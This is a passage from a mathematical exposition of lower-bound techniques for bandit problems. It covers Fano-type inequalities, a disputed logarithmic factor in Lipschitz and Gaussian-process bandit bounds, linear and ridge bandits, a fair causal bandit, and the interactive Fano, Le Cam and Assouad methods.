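The first term is the loss from restricting play to the grid, and the other two come from the guarantee for MOSS. Choosing $m$ to balance the first two terms gives the same order as the lower bound from Pinsker's inequality, with no logarithm. For fixed $d$, $L$ and $\sigma$, the claimed lower bound eventually exceeds this upper bound, so the claimed bound is false, though the excess can take many rounds to appear. In the example with a million rounds, the upper bound is about 395,000, while the disputed factor is only about 2.4.

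The logarithm looked plausible partly because it matched a known upper bound. Singh cites a 2011 algorithm by Bubeck and colleagues whose regret guarantee for Lipschitz functions contains the same factor $(\log T)^{1/(d+2)}$. The guarantee for LiP-UCB, Ozaki and Liu's new algorithm, contains it too. Had the lower bound been correct, both algorithms would have been optimal up to constants. Ozaki and Liu leave open whether the factor in their guarantee reflects a weakness of LiP-UCB or only of its analysis.

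LiP-UCB extends the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm, a 1972 method for noiseless observations. That algorithm always queries a point that maximizes the largest function consistent with the data. Ozaki and Liu prove that the regret of LiP-UCB is at most $2L$ in one dimension for every $T$, and at most $3\sqrt d\,L\,T^{(d-1)/d}$ in higher dimensions. The table gives the dependence on $T$ with the other quantities fixed.

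| Setting and result | $d$ dimensions | One dimension |
|---|---|---|
| No noise, best possible rate | $T^{(d-1)/d}$ | constant |
| Noise, lower bound from Pinsker's inequality | $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Noise, MOSS on a grid | $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Noise, guarantee for LiP-UCB | $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}(\log T)^{1/(d+2)}$ | $T^{2/3}(\log T)^{1/3}$ |
| Noise, disputed lower bound | $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}(\log T)^{1/(d+2)}$ | $T^{2/3}(\log T)^{1/3}$ |

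The error affects only the logarithm in Singh's noisy lower bounds. The visit-count argument with Pinsker's inequality gives the same power of $T$ for the other smoothness classes. Singh's lower bounds without noise don't use Fano's inequality. Their proofs use at least $2T$ bumps, so the $T$ queries must miss at least half of them.

### A Fano inequality for the reverse divergence

There is a correct inequality that uses $\mathrm{KL}(P_0\|P_j)$, but its conclusion is different. Krishnamurthy, Athey and colleagues (2023), in *Proportional Response*, credit it to Raginsky and Rakhlin's *Lower Bounds for Passive and Active Learning* (2011). Let $J$ be uniform on $M\ge2$ environments and let $Q$ be any reference law. If a guess is right with probability at least $1-\delta$, then

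$$\Big(1-\frac1M\Big)\log\frac1\delta-\log2\;\le\;\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_j).$$

The proof again compares the real experiment with a decoupled one, but with the order reversed. In the decoupled experiment, the record comes from $Q$ and is independent of $J$, so the guess is wrong with probability $1-\tfrac1M$. In the real experiment it is wrong with some probability $e\le\delta$. The divergence from the decoupled law to the real one is the average of $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_j)$, and data processing gives

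$$\mathrm{kl}\big(1-\tfrac1M,\,e\big)\le\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_j).$$

The last step uses the bound $\mathrm{kl}(p,q)\ge p\log(1/q)-\log2$, which Gerchinovitz and colleagues list among their tools. Setting $p=1-e$ and $q=\tfrac1M$ gives the ordinary Fano inequality.

While the ordinary inequality compares information with $\log M$, the reverse one compares the divergence with $\log(1/\delta)$, and the number of environments hardly affects the bound. If the average reverse divergence is $D$ and $M$ is large, the error probability is at least about $\tfrac12e^{-D}$. In the blank-record example, this bound is $\tfrac12M^{-\alpha}$, half the true value. With a million environments and $\alpha=\tfrac14$, the bound is 1.6% and the true error is 3.2%. For the $16^{16}$ environments of Ozaki and Liu, the bound is $\tfrac1{32}$, which is consistent with their guess.

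This inequality also proves the $\sqrt{KT}$ rate. In the $K$-armed family, we can again guess the arm played in a random round, so that the average regret is $T\Delta$ times the error probability. Taking $P_0$ as the reference law, we find that the average regret is at least

$$T\Delta\,\exp\left(-\frac{T\Delta^2/(2K)+\log2}{1-1/K}\right).$$

The best gap is $\sqrt{(K-1)/T}$, and for large $K$ the bound is about $0.30\sqrt{KT}$. With 10,000 arms and $10^8$ rounds, this is about 303,000, more than the 219,000 from the repaired Fano argument but less than the 500,000 from Pinsker's inequality.

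Most of the remaining loss comes from the $\log2$. The proof needs only the entropy of an event with probability $1/K$, which is close to zero when there are many arms. With that entropy in place of $\log2$, the bound rises to about 606,000, and its constant approaches $e^{-1/2}\approx0.61$. With 64 arms and 10,000 rounds, the new bound is 444, compared with 388 from Pinsker's inequality. So the reverse divergence isn't a poor choice for this problem if we pair it with the right inequality.

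Krishnamurthy and colleagues apply the inequality to *contextual bandits*, in which the learner sees some information, such as a patient's history, before each choice. They ask how well a learner can do during an experiment if it must also recommend a good treatment rule at the end. In their construction, a default action is best unless one of many combinations of context and action has a higher reward. In the null environment no combination does, so each test of an alternative adds regret. The reverse divergence counts exactly these tests. Requiring a reliable final recommendation therefore gives a lower bound on regret during the experiment.

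### An environment that costs nothing

The null environment causes a separate problem if we include it in the family that the learner must identify. All its arms are equally good, so every policy has zero regret there. A learner that always plays arm $j$ has zero regret in both environment $j$ and the null environment, so the separation condition fails for any positive level of regret.

The mistake is most serious in proofs that use a worst-case form of Fano's inequality. Such a proof shows that the error probability is at least $\tfrac12$ in some environment, but if that environment is the null one, the bound implies nothing about regret. An average over many environments is less affected. With 64 arms and the null environment, an average error of $\tfrac12$ over all 65 environments still leaves an average of at least 0.49 over the other 64. With only two arms and the null environment, it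 leaves an average of at least 0.25 over the other two.

*Manifold-Aware Information Gain and Lower Bounds for Gaussian-Process Bandits* drops the zero function from its family for this reason. We can still use the null environment's transcript law as a reference, because a reference need not belong to the family.

### The same logarithm in Gaussian-process bandits

*Gaussian-process bandits* also have a continuum of arms. The worst-case version of the problem assumes that the reward function has a bounded norm in a space defined by a *kernel*, a function that describes how strongly the rewards at two points are related. For the widely used Matérn kernels, a parameter $\nu$ controls how smooth the functions are. According to Singh, Scarlett and colleagues proved in 2017 that the regret on the cube is at least of order

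$$\sigma^{\frac{2\nu}{2\nu+d}}\;T^{\frac{\nu+d}{2\nu+d}}.$$

Singh's theorem claims to improve this by a logarithmic factor, but that improvement depends on the reversed lemma.

*Manifold-Aware Information Gain and Lower Bounds for Gaussian-Process Bandits* gives a lower bound for curved spaces such as the surface of a sphere, again with an extra factor of $(\log T)^{\nu/(2\nu+d)}$. The objection about direction does not apply to its proof, because the proof applies Fano's inequality to the mutual information. The paper also calculates the average of $\mathrm{KL}(P_0\|P_j)$ but explicitly sets it aside.

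The problem is in the bound on that mutual information. Let $s_j$ be the probability that the learner queries bump $j$ in a given round when bump $j$ is the real one, and let $I$ be the information it has by then. The proof uses the inequality

$$\sum_{j=1}^Ms_j\le1+\sqrt{2MI},$$

which it attributes to Pinsker's inequality and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Those two inequalities give only $1+M\sqrt{I/2}$. Suppose there are 100 bumps and the learner already knows which one is real. If it queries that bump, the sum is 100. The information is $\log100\approx4.6$ nats, so the stated limit is about 31, while the valid one is about 153. The stated inequality fails in this way whenever there are at least six bumps.

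With the valid inequality, the proof no longer gives the logarithmic factor. The paper limits the information to essentially $Th^2/(2M\sigma^2)$, the amount that a learner with fixed queries could collect. In the $K$-armed bandit, an adaptive learner can exceed the corresponding amount by a logarithmic factor.

The extra factor is wrong in at least one case. On a circle with $\tfrac12<\nu<1$, a function of bounded norm changes by at most a constant times $|x-y|^\nu$ between nearby points $x$ and $y$. The regret of MOSS on $m$ evenly spaced points is therefore at most on the order of $Tm^{-\nu}+\sqrt{mT}$. Choosing $m$ near $T^{1/(2\nu+1)}$ gives regret of order $T^{(\nu+1)/(2\nu+1)}$, with no logarithm. The rest of the lower bound is sound, since Ozaki and Liu's visit-count argument, applied to the same bumps, gives the same powers of $T$ and of the space's volume.

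## How does the method work when actions share structure?

In many problems, one reward is evidence about many actions. For example, a service that describes films by their features can use one rating to learn about every film with similar features. The simplest model of this kind is the *linear bandit*. An action is a vector $a$ of length at most 1 in $\mathbb R^d$, and the environment is an unknown vector $\theta$ of length $r$. The reward is the inner product $\langle\theta,a\rangle$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The best action is $u=\theta/r$, which has mean reward $r$. We call $\langle u,a\rangle$ the *alignment* of an action $a$. An action with alignment $x$ has expected regret $r(1-x)$ per round.

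### The missing factor

There are infinitely many actions, but a finite family of environments is enough for a lower bound. Choosing vectors of random signs shows that $\mathbb R^d$ contains at least $e^{d/16}$ directions that are pairwise at least 60 degrees apart. Take one environment for each direction, so that $\log M$ is about $d/16$. The best compromise between two such directions lies halfway between them. Its alignment with each is at most $\cos30^\circ\approx0.866$, so it loses at least $0.134r$ per round in at least one of the two environments. No course of play can therefore have regret below $0.134\,Tr$ in both, and the usual argument gives an average regret of at least

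$$0.134\,Tr\left(1-\frac{I+\log2}{d/16}\right).$$

We bound $I$ using pure noise as the reference distribution. Each pull of action $a$ then contributes $\langle\theta,a\rangle^2/2$ nats, which is at most $r^2/2$, so $T$ rounds contribute at most $Tr^2/2$. This total must stay below a fraction of $d$, which limits $r$ to a constant times $\sqrt{d/T}$ and gives a regret bound of order $\sqrt{dT}$. The true rate is $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, so in 100 dimensions this bound is too small by a factor of about 10.

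A learner can approach the limit of $r^2/2$ nats per round only if it already plays the best action. At the start, it does not know where $\theta$ points. If $\theta$ is equally likely to point in any direction, the squared alignment of any fixed action is at most $1/d$ on average, so the first pull yields at most $r^2/(2d)$ nats. If this limit held for every pull, the total would be at most $Tr^2/(2d)$. We could then take $r$ of order $d/\sqrt T$, and the regret bound would have the right order.

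But after the first pull, the learner uses its rewards to choose better actions. *Statistical Complexity and Optimal Algorithms for Non-linear Ridge Bandits* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2024) handles this with a recursion. The information gathered so far limits the alignment of the next action, which in turn limits how much information that action can add.

For linear rewards we can work the recursion out directly. If the transcript so far carries $I$ nats about $\theta$, the mean squared alignment of the next action is at most $(4I+1.4)/d$. The next pull then adds at most $r^2(2I+0.7)/d$ nats. The limit on the gain is proportional to what the learner already has, plus a constant, so the limit on the total grows exponentially:

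$$I\le0.35\left(e^{2r^2T/d}-1\right).$$

This stays below a multiple of $d$ only if $r^2$ is at most of order $d\log d/T$. The regret bound rises from $\sqrt{dT}$ to $\sqrt{dT\log d}$, which is still well below $d\sqrt T$.

The recursion overestimates how much the learner gains from each reward because it compares the reward with pure noise. For example, a learner that knows it has found an action with alignment one half expects a reward of $r/2$, so it learns little from receiving about that much. The information gained depends on how uncertain the learner is about the mean reward, not on how large that mean is.

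Chen and colleagues make this precise with a Gaussian prior. Let the coordinates of $\theta$ be independent with mean 0 and variance $r^2/d$, so that the length of $\theta$ is typically close to $r$. After any history, the learner's uncertainty about $\theta$ is still Gaussian. Its variance in a given direction depends only on which actions the learner has played, and it never increases. If $v_t$ is the variance of $\langle\theta,a_t\rangle$ just before round $t$, that round adds on average

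$$\tfrac12\log(1+v_t)\;\le\;\frac{v_t}{2}\;\le\;\frac{r^2}{2d}$$

nats. So the limit for the first pull holds for every pull, however well aligned the learner's actions become. Keeping track of how the variances shrink gives the slightly better total

$$I\le\frac d2\log\left(1+\frac{Tr^2}{d^2}\right).$$

With 100 dimensions, a million rounds and $r=0.1$, the crude bound allows 5,000 nats of information. The per-round limit reduces this to 50 nats, and the formula with the logarithm reduces it to about 35.

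### From information to a final decision

A Gaussian prior has no finite list of environments to identify, so Fano's inequality needs a different denominator. Chen and colleagues use the probability of a lucky blind guess. Let $L(\theta,a)$ be the loss from choosing action $a$ as a final decision after $T$ rounds, and let $I_{\max}$ be the most information about $\theta$ that any policy can collect in those rounds. Suppose that for every fixed action $a$,

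$$\Pr\big(L(\theta,a)\le\Delta\big)\le\tfrac14e^{-2I_{\max}},$$

where the probability is over the prior. Then every learner's final decision has an expected loss of at least $\Delta/2$ in some environment.

This extends approximate recovery to a general prior. If a guess made without data is good enough with probability at most $\rho$, then $\log(1/\rho)$ replaces $\log(M/N_{\max})$. The condition makes $\log(1/\rho)$ at least twice $I_{\max}+\log 2$, so the final decision loses more than $\Delta$ with probability at least $1/2$. Because $I_{\max}$ covers every policy, the rest of the proof is a calculation about the prior.

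In the linear bandit, a decision counts as close if its squared distance from the best action is at most $\tfrac12$. A fixed action is close with probability at most $2^{-(d+1)/2}$, because the directions near it make up a tiny part of a high-dimensional sphere. In 100 dimensions this bound is less than $10^{-15}$, and its natural logarithm is about $-35$. The condition therefore holds as long as no policy can gain more than 16.8 nats of information.

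A decision that is not close loses at least a quarter of the length of $\theta$, since

$$\|\theta\|-\langle\theta,a\rangle\;\ge\;\frac{\|\theta\|}2\,\left\|a-\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\right\|^2.$$

Chen and colleagues also discard the rare draws in which $\theta$ is more than twice its typical length. This at most doubles the bound on the information. If $r$ is a small constant times $d/\sqrt T$ and $T\ge d^2$, the final decision has an expected loss of order $d/\sqrt T$.

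This implies a bound on regret. Given any policy, let the final decision be the action from a randomly chosen round. Its expected loss is the regret divided by $T$, so the regret is at least of order $d\sqrt T$. With 100 dimensions and a million rounds, the regret is at least 4,200. The same calculation with the crude information bound gives only about 580.

According to Chen and colleagues, lower bounds based on the Decision-Estimation Coefficient, a general measure of how much exploration a problem requires, give only $\sqrt{d/T}$ for the final decision. They attribute one factor of $\sqrt d$ to the difficulty of exploring and the other to the difficulty of estimating a vector with $d$ coordinates. The Fano argument includes the estimation factor because the blind guess's chance of success falls exponentially with $d$.

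### One coordinate at a time

*Assouad's method* reaches the same rate without identifying $\theta$ as a whole. Let each coordinate of $\theta$ independently be $r/\sqrt d$ or $-r/\sqrt d$ with equal probability. Each coordinate in which an action has the wrong sign adds at least $r/(2d)$ to that round's regret. Regret is therefore at least $r/(2d)$ times the total number of wrong signs over all rounds, and we can treat each sign as a separate problem with two hypotheses.

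Flipping sign $j$ changes the mean reward of action $a$ by $2r|a_j|/\sqrt d$. A pull of $a$ thus contributes $2r^2a_j^2/d$ nats towards learning that sign. The learner may concentrate on any coordinate it likes, but the squares $a_j^2$ add up to at most 1. Over $T$ rounds, a sign therefore receives $2r^2T/d^2$ nats on average. With Pinsker's inequality, the average regret is at least

$$\frac{Tr}4\left(1-\frac{r\sqrt T}d\right),$$

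and $r=d/(2\sqrt T)$ gives $\tfrac1{16}d\sqrt T$. In the example with a million rounds, this is 6,250.

This proof is shorter than the Fano argument and gives a better constant here. It uses the length limit on each action, so it needs no bound on alignment. But it requires a loss that splits into coordinates, and its lower bound is at most $Tr/4$ even if every sign is a coin flip, while a learner with no information has regret close to $Tr$. This gap matters when we ask how long a learner needs to reach an alignment of one half when $\theta$ has length 1. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that an earlier proof on the hypercube proves that order $d^2$ rounds are necessary, but only for learners that must get much closer to $\theta$ than an alignment of one half. They prove the same requirement for an alignment of one half by bounding the conditional variance of the rewards.

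Arias-Castro and colleagues used the same accounting in the adaptive sensing problem, where each measurement is an inner product with an unknown sparse vector. Suppose the vector has $n$ entries, of which $k$ on average are non-zero and equal to $\mu$, and the learner makes $m$ measurements with noise of variance 1. They show that any method of finding the non-zero entries makes at least

$$k\left(1-\frac\mu2\sqrt{\frac mn}\right)$$

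mistakes on average. With 10,000 entries, 100 of them non-zero and equal to 2, and 2,500 measurements, that is at least 50 mistakes. Reporting that every entry is zero, without looking at the data, makes 100.

Arias-Castro and colleagues prove that when the non-zero entries have the least favourable size, adaptive measurements can improve on measurements fixed in advance by at most a logarithmic factor. A larger gain might seem possible, because a learner could spend half its measurements finding the non-zero entries and the other half measuring only those. If the first half succeeded, the squared error in this example would be about 50 times smaller than $k/m$ per entry, which is roughly what fixed measurements can reach. But when the entries have the least favourable size, the learner uses up its measurements finding them.

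As mentioned earlier, they warn that Fano arguments are difficult here because it is hard to limit how well an adaptive measurement lines up with the unknown vector. Communication theory shows that feedback barely increases the information a Gaussian channel can carry, but this result doesn't remove the difficulty. Unlike a sender, who controls the signal, a learner can produce a strong signal only if it already knows roughly where the vector points.

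The variance argument for linear bandits does not remove this obstacle because variance can rise under a sparse prior, whereas under a Gaussian prior the variance in every direction can only fall. An entry with a 1% chance of being non-zero has variance $0.0099\mu^2$. If the early results raise that chance to 50%, the variance becomes $0.25\mu^2$, about 25 times as large, and the next measurement of that entry can be far more informative than the first. A limit on the information from the first measurement therefore does not limit the information from later ones. The warning therefore concerns particular priors and measurements, and Arias-Castro and colleagues cite bandit problems in which Fano arguments work.

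### Non-linear rewards and the burn-in period

Learning can be much harder at the start when rewards depend non-linearly on alignment. In a *ridge bandit*, the mean reward is $f(\langle\theta,a\rangle)$, where $\theta$ has length 1 and $f$ is a known increasing function with $f(0)=0$ and $f(1)=1$. If $f(x)=x^3$ and there are 100 dimensions, a random action has an alignment of about 0.1, so its mean reward is only about 0.001 in size. Detecting a reward that small takes on the order of a million pulls. At an alignment of one half, the mean reward is 0.125, and 64 pulls are enough to detect it.

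Rajaraman and colleagues call the time a learner needs to reach an alignment of one half the *burn-in period*. The recursion is much better suited to this problem than to linear bandits, because what slows the learner down is the small size of the early rewards. Let $I_t$ be the mutual information between $\theta$ and the first $t$ rounds. Measured against pure noise, the next reward adds at most half its mean square:

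$$I_{t+1}\le I_t+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[f(\langle\theta,a_{t+1}\rangle)^2\big].$$

In the other direction, choosing an action with alignment $\varepsilon$ takes information of order $d\varepsilon^2$. If we treat $I_t$ as $d\varepsilon_t^2$, where $\varepsilon_t$ is the best alignment the learner can have reached, the two facts combine into

$$\varepsilon_{t+1}^2=\varepsilon_t^2+\frac cd\,f(\varepsilon_t)^2$$

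for a constant $c$. (If $f$ can be larger in size at $-x$ than at $x$, the larger value goes into the formula.) The starting point $\varepsilon_1$ is about $1/\sqrt d$, up to a logarithm, because random actions already do that well.

Dividing each step in $\varepsilon^2$ by its speed gives the number of rounds needed to reach an alignment of one half, which is of order

$$d\int_{1/\sqrt d}^{1/2}\frac{d(x^2)}{f(x)^2}.$$

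For the cubic function, the integral is about $d^2/2$, so the burn-in period is of order $d^3$. According to the formula, the learner spends about 94% of that period doubling its initial alignment from $1/\sqrt d$ to $2/\sqrt d$.

However, this argument treats an average as if it held in every run. Fano's inequality bounds the probability that the alignment exceeds $\varepsilon$ only by something like $I/(d\varepsilon^2)$, and Rajaraman and colleagues show that this bound can be accurate. A learner might find a good direction in a few lucky runs and nothing in the rest. In 100 dimensions, a learner needs less than 0.2 nats of mutual information to reach an alignment of at least one half in 1% of runs. With the cubic function, those runs add more than 150 times as much to the mean squared reward as all the other runs would with an alignment of 0.1. The recursion then no longer describes a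 typical run.

The proof must also rule out a lucky jump in each round, and there may be $d^3$ rounds. Adding up the failure probabilities from Fano's inequality over that many rounds gives a total far above 1, so the induction needs a failure probability that falls exponentially with $d\varepsilon^2$.

Rajaraman and colleagues get this by replacing KL divergence with the *chi-squared divergence*,

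$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i\frac{p_i^2}{q_i}-1.$$

The chi-squared divergence averages the likelihood ratio under $P$, whereas KL divergence averages its logarithm, so rare outcomes with very large ratios count for much more. The matching measure of information, the *$\chi^2$-informativity* $I_{\chi^2}$, is the smallest chi-squared divergence from the joint law of $\theta$ and the data to a law in which the data are independent of $\theta$. The learner that succeeds in 1% of runs has less than 0.2 nats of mutual information but a $\chi^2$-informativity of well over 1,000.

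Data processing works for chi-squared divergence too. If an event has probability $q$ when the action is independent of $\theta$, then in the real experiment its probability is at most $q+\sqrt{q\,I_{\chi^2}}$. A fixed action has alignment above $\varepsilon$ with a probability that is exponentially small in $d\varepsilon^2$. So for constants $c_0$ and $c_1$,

$$\Pr\big(|\langle\theta,a\rangle|>\varepsilon\big)\le c_1e^{-c_0d\varepsilon^2}\sqrt{1+I_{\chi^2}}.$$

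This has the exponential decay that Fano's inequality lacks. The price is that $\chi^2$-informativity has no chain rule, so we cannot simply add up the contributions of the rounds. Rajaraman and colleagues get around this by conditioning on the event $E_t$ that every alignment up to round $t$ has stayed below its limit $\varepsilon_s$. On this event no reward can be unexpectedly informative, and the informativity $I_t'$ given $E_t$ satisfies

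$$1+I_t'\;\le\;\frac{e^{f(\varepsilon_t)^2}}{\Pr(E_t\mid E_{t-1})^2}\,\big(1+I_{t-1}'\big).$$

Apart from the correction for conditioning, the logarithm of $1+I_t'$ grows by at most $f(\varepsilon_t)^2$ per round, so it replaces the mutual information used in the informal argument. If $\delta$ is the failure probability allowed in each round, the theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-t\delta$, the alignments stay below the limits from the recursion in every round up to $t$, not only in round $t$.

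For the cubic function, Rajaraman and colleagues find that the minimax regret is of order

$$\min\{T,\;d^3+d\sqrt T\}$$

up to logarithms. In 100 dimensions, regret grows in proportion to $T$ for about a million rounds. It then stays nearly flat until about 100 million rounds, when the cost of learning $\theta$ more precisely catches up with the cost of the burn-in period. After that it grows like $\sqrt T$, as in a linear bandit.

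Their algorithm gets through the burn-in period by building a good action out of many weak ones. It looks for perpendicular directions that each have an alignment of about $1/\sqrt d$, and combines them. To test a new direction, it adds the direction to the best combination found so far, where $f$ is steeper. In 100 dimensions, a new direction with alignment 0.1 has a mean reward of 0.001 by itself. Moving from an alignment of 0.5 to 0.6 raises the mean reward from 0.125 to 0.216, which is far easier to detect. (The real algorithm also rescales the combined action to keep its length below 1, which reduces the difference somewhat.)

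Learners that do not exploit this effect need a longer burn-in. For $f(x)=x^p$ with $p\ge2$, the best burn-in period is of order $d^p$, but a learner that fixes its actions in advance needs at least order $d^{p+1}$ rounds. In the cubic example, the increase is from a million rounds to 100 million. Rajaraman and colleagues prove the same $d^{p+1}$ lower bound for a standard algorithm based on upper confidence bounds, at least if it breaks ties unfavourably. For fixed actions, ordinary Fano is enough, because the actions are independent of $\theta$ and there is no recursion to control.

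The recursion is still weak in the linear case: for $f(x)=x$, it gives a burn-in period of only order $d$, while the true order is $d^2$. Rajaraman and colleagues conjecture that replacing pure noise by the learner's own prediction of each reward would give a sharp bound for general $f$. The gain per round would then depend on the slope of $f$, as it does in the analysis of their algorithm. But the proof would need a high-probability bound on the conditional variance, and for most functions the distribution of $\theta$ given the data is too complicated to derive one. They proved such a bound for linear rewards and, in 2024, left the general case open.

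### When information is expensive

In some problems, unlike those so far, the only informative actions are bad ones, and regret then grows faster than $\sqrt T$. *Minimax Optimal Regret for Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness* (Huh, Bae and Lee, 2026) studies an example in which the learner must be fair as well as earn high rewards. Rewards are 0 or 1, and their means follow a logistic model with an unknown parameter. An action is fair to a person if changing a protected attribute of that person, such as sex, would change the action's expected reward by no more than a set tolerance. The learner never sees the reward it would have received with the attribute changed, so it has to infer fairness from the rewards it does see. Its *joint loss* is its regret against the best fair action plus the total amount by which its actions exceed the tolerance.

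In the worst case, the observed rewards contain no information about fairness. Huh and colleagues give an example with two actions, whose mean rewards are $\tfrac34$ and $\tfrac12$. In one environment, both actions are fair. In the other, changing the protected attribute would lower the first action's mean reward to $\tfrac18$, so only the second action is fair. The observed rewards have the same distribution in both environments, so every policy has an expected joint loss of at least $T/8$ in one of them.

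To exclude such cases, they assume that actions chosen uniformly at random would eventually reveal every direction of the parameter. Learning is then possible, but it can still be expensive. Their lower bound uses $M$ environments and three kinds of action:

- There are $M$ candidate actions with the same mean reward, and only candidate $j$ is fair in environment $j$.
- A safe action is always fair and pays slightly less than the candidates.
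- Informative actions are also fair, but each pull loses at least a constant amount.

Playing the safe action or the wrong candidate for one round incurs a loss on the scale of $\alpha$. Those actions have the same rewards in every environment, so they give no information about $J$. One pull of an informative action gives at most a constant times $\alpha^2/D$ nats, where $D$ measures how poorly the observed rewards reflect fairness.

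Suppose first that the learner makes fewer than about $D\log M/(10\alpha^2)$ informative pulls on average. The transcript then carries less than $\tfrac14\log M$ nats about $J$. The action in any given round is itself a guess at $J$, and Fano's inequality shows that this guess is wrong at least a quarter of the time when $M\ge4$. Each wrong guess costs order $\alpha$, so the total is of order $\alpha T$. If the learner makes more informative pulls than that, the pulls themselves cost at least order $D\log M/\alpha^2$. Either way, the joint loss is at least of order

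$$\min\left\{\frac{D\log M}{\alpha^2},\;\alpha T\right\}.$$

The first term falls as $\alpha$ grows and the second rises, so the best choice makes them equal. That gives $\alpha^3=D\log M/T$, and substituting it into $\alpha T$ gives

$$(D\log M)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

In an ordinary bandit with gap $\alpha$, detecting the gap also takes order $1/\alpha^2$ pulls, but each adds only $\alpha$ to the regret. Learning therefore adds regret of order $1/\alpha$ instead of $1/\alpha^2$, which leads to the familiar $\sqrt T$. The exponent in $T^{2/3}$ is larger only because each informative pull adds a constant amount of regret. With a million rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000, while $\sqrt T$ is 1,000.

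The crude information bound is too weak to show this. If we let every round contribute $\alpha^2/D$ nats, the total is at most $T\alpha^2/D$, and the argument proves a loss of only $\sqrt{DT\log M}$. To get the right exponent, the proof has to count only the informative pulls and add up the loss the learner incurs on each one.

Huh and colleagues also give an algorithm that matches the bound up to logarithms when $T$ is large. It explores at random for $m$ rounds, which adds regret of at most order $m$, and then plays the action that looks best among those that might be fair. Each later round adds regret of about $\sqrt{V/m}$, apart from logarithms and a factor for the number of candidates, where $V$ is the difficulty of estimating the relevant quantities and is of order $D$ in the lower-bound family. The total is about $m+T\sqrt{V/m}$, which is smallest when $m$ is of order $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.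 A second version of the algorithm uses the width of its confidence intervals to determine when to stop exploring, so it does not require $V$ as an input.

Huh and colleagues first prove the exponent $\tfrac23$ using only two environments and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality. Fano's inequality then adds the factor $(\log M)^{1/3}$. With $K$ actions and a $d$-dimensional parameter, they can make $\log M$ as large as a constant times the smaller of $\log K$ and $d$, so the lower bound grows as $K$ and $d$ increase together, as well as with the number of rounds.

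## Can the argument do without strict separation?

The classical Fano argument needs a family in which no course of play has low regret in two environments at once. Chen and colleagues consider this requirement the argument's most important limitation, because general classes of environments rarely satisfy it. They see two other limitations: the textbook method covers only data that the learner does not influence, and its information term is a mutual information, which depends on everything the policy does over $T$ rounds.

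The interactive Fano method replaces the separation condition with the probability that a transcript drawn independently of the true environment has low loss in that environment.

### The interactive Fano theorem

The theorem holds for many divergences at once. For any convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, the *f-divergence* is

$$D_f(P,Q)=\sum_i q_i\,f\!\left(\frac{p_i}{q_i}\right).$$

The function $f(x)=x\log x$ gives $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$, and $f(x)=-\log x$ gives the reverse divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$. Similarly, $f(x)=(\sqrt x-1)^2$ gives squared Hellinger distance, and $f(x)=\tfrac12|x-1|$ gives total variation. All four satisfy the data-processing inequality. We write $D_f(x,y)$ for the divergence between two Bernoulli distributions with success probabilities $x$ and $y$.

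Fix a policy, a prior $w$ on the environments and a loss level $c$. Let $L(\nu,H)$ be the loss of transcript $H$ in environment $\nu$, and let $P_\nu$ be the transcript's law there. Choose any reference law $Q$, and let

$$\rho=\Pr\big(L(\nu,H)<c\big)\qquad\text{when }\nu\sim w\text{ and }H\sim Q\text{ independently}.$$

For every $\delta$ with $1-\delta\ge\rho$, the theorem is

$$\mathbb E_{\nu\sim w}\big[D_f(P_\nu,Q)\big]<D_f(1-\delta,\rho)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\Pr\big(L(\nu,H)\ge c\big)\ge\delta.$$

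The last probability refers to the real experiment, in which $H$ comes from $P_\nu$. By Markov's inequality, the expected loss is then at least $c\,\delta$.

The proof follows that of the ordinary inequality, except that the decoupled transcript comes from $Q$ and the one fact we keep is whether the loss is below $c$. This happens with some probability $s$ in the real experiment and with probability $\rho$ in the other. The environment has the same prior in both, so the divergence between the two joint laws is the average of $D_f(P_\nu,Q)$. Data processing gives

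$$D_f(s,\rho)\le\mathbb E_{\nu\sim w}\big[D_f(P_\nu,Q)\big]<D_f(1-\delta,\rho).$$

As $x$ rises above $\rho$, $D_f(x,\rho)$ never decreases, so $s$ must be below $1-\delta$. (This monotonicity is itself a case of data processing, because suitable random flips of the outcome move $x$ towards $\rho$ and leave $\rho$ where it is.)

Chen and colleagues call the transcript drawn from $Q$ "ghost data". If the separation condition holds for $M$ equally likely environments, each transcript has loss below $c$ in at most one of them, so $\rho\le1/M$ for every $Q$. If we then use KL divergence and take the mixture $\bar P$ as the reference, the average divergence is the mutual information, and we recover the classical bound.

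The theorem still works when separation fails for a few environments. Adding the null environment to the family with 64 arms breaks the separation condition. But any given transcript has regret below $T\Delta/2$ in at most two environments, the null and one other, so $\rho\le\tfrac2{65}$. If the transcript carries 1 nat of information about the environment, the regret is at least $T\Delta/2$ with probability at least 0.51, averaged over the 65 environments.

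More importantly, $\rho$ can depend on the policy. The earlier example had a safe arm that pays $0.9\Delta$ in every environment, which reduces the separation level to $0.1\,T\Delta$. A policy that plays this arm in at most half the rounds cannot have regret below $0.3\,T\Delta$ in two environments at once. For such a policy, with its own mixture as the reference, we can use $c=0.3\,T\Delta$ and still have $\rho\le\tfrac1{64}$. A policy that always plays the safe arm has regret $0.1\,T\Delta$ in every environment, so $\rho$ is 1 at this level and the theorem gives no bound.

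### Le Cam and Assouad

*Le Cam's method* is the standard name for lower bounds from two environments, where the usual form of Fano's inequality has no content. Let the two environments be equally likely and satisfy the separation condition at level $c$, so that $\rho\le\tfrac12$. The total variation distance from either transcript law to their mixture is $\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_2)$, and the distance between success probabilities $1-\delta$ and $\tfrac12$ is $\tfrac12-\delta$. The theorem therefore applies to every $\delta$ below $\tfrac12(1-\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_2))$, and the expected loss is at least

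$$\frac c2\big(1-\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_2)\big).$$

This is $c$ times the error probability of the best test between the two environments.

The same calculation works for two groups of environments if every member of one group is separated from every member of the other, with $P_1$ and $P_2$ now mixtures over the groups. Assouad's method applies this to each of $d$ signs in turn, grouping the environments by whether that sign is plus or minus. Adding the $d$ bounds gives an expected loss of at least $\tfrac{dc}2(1-\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the largest total variation distance between two environments that differ in one sign.

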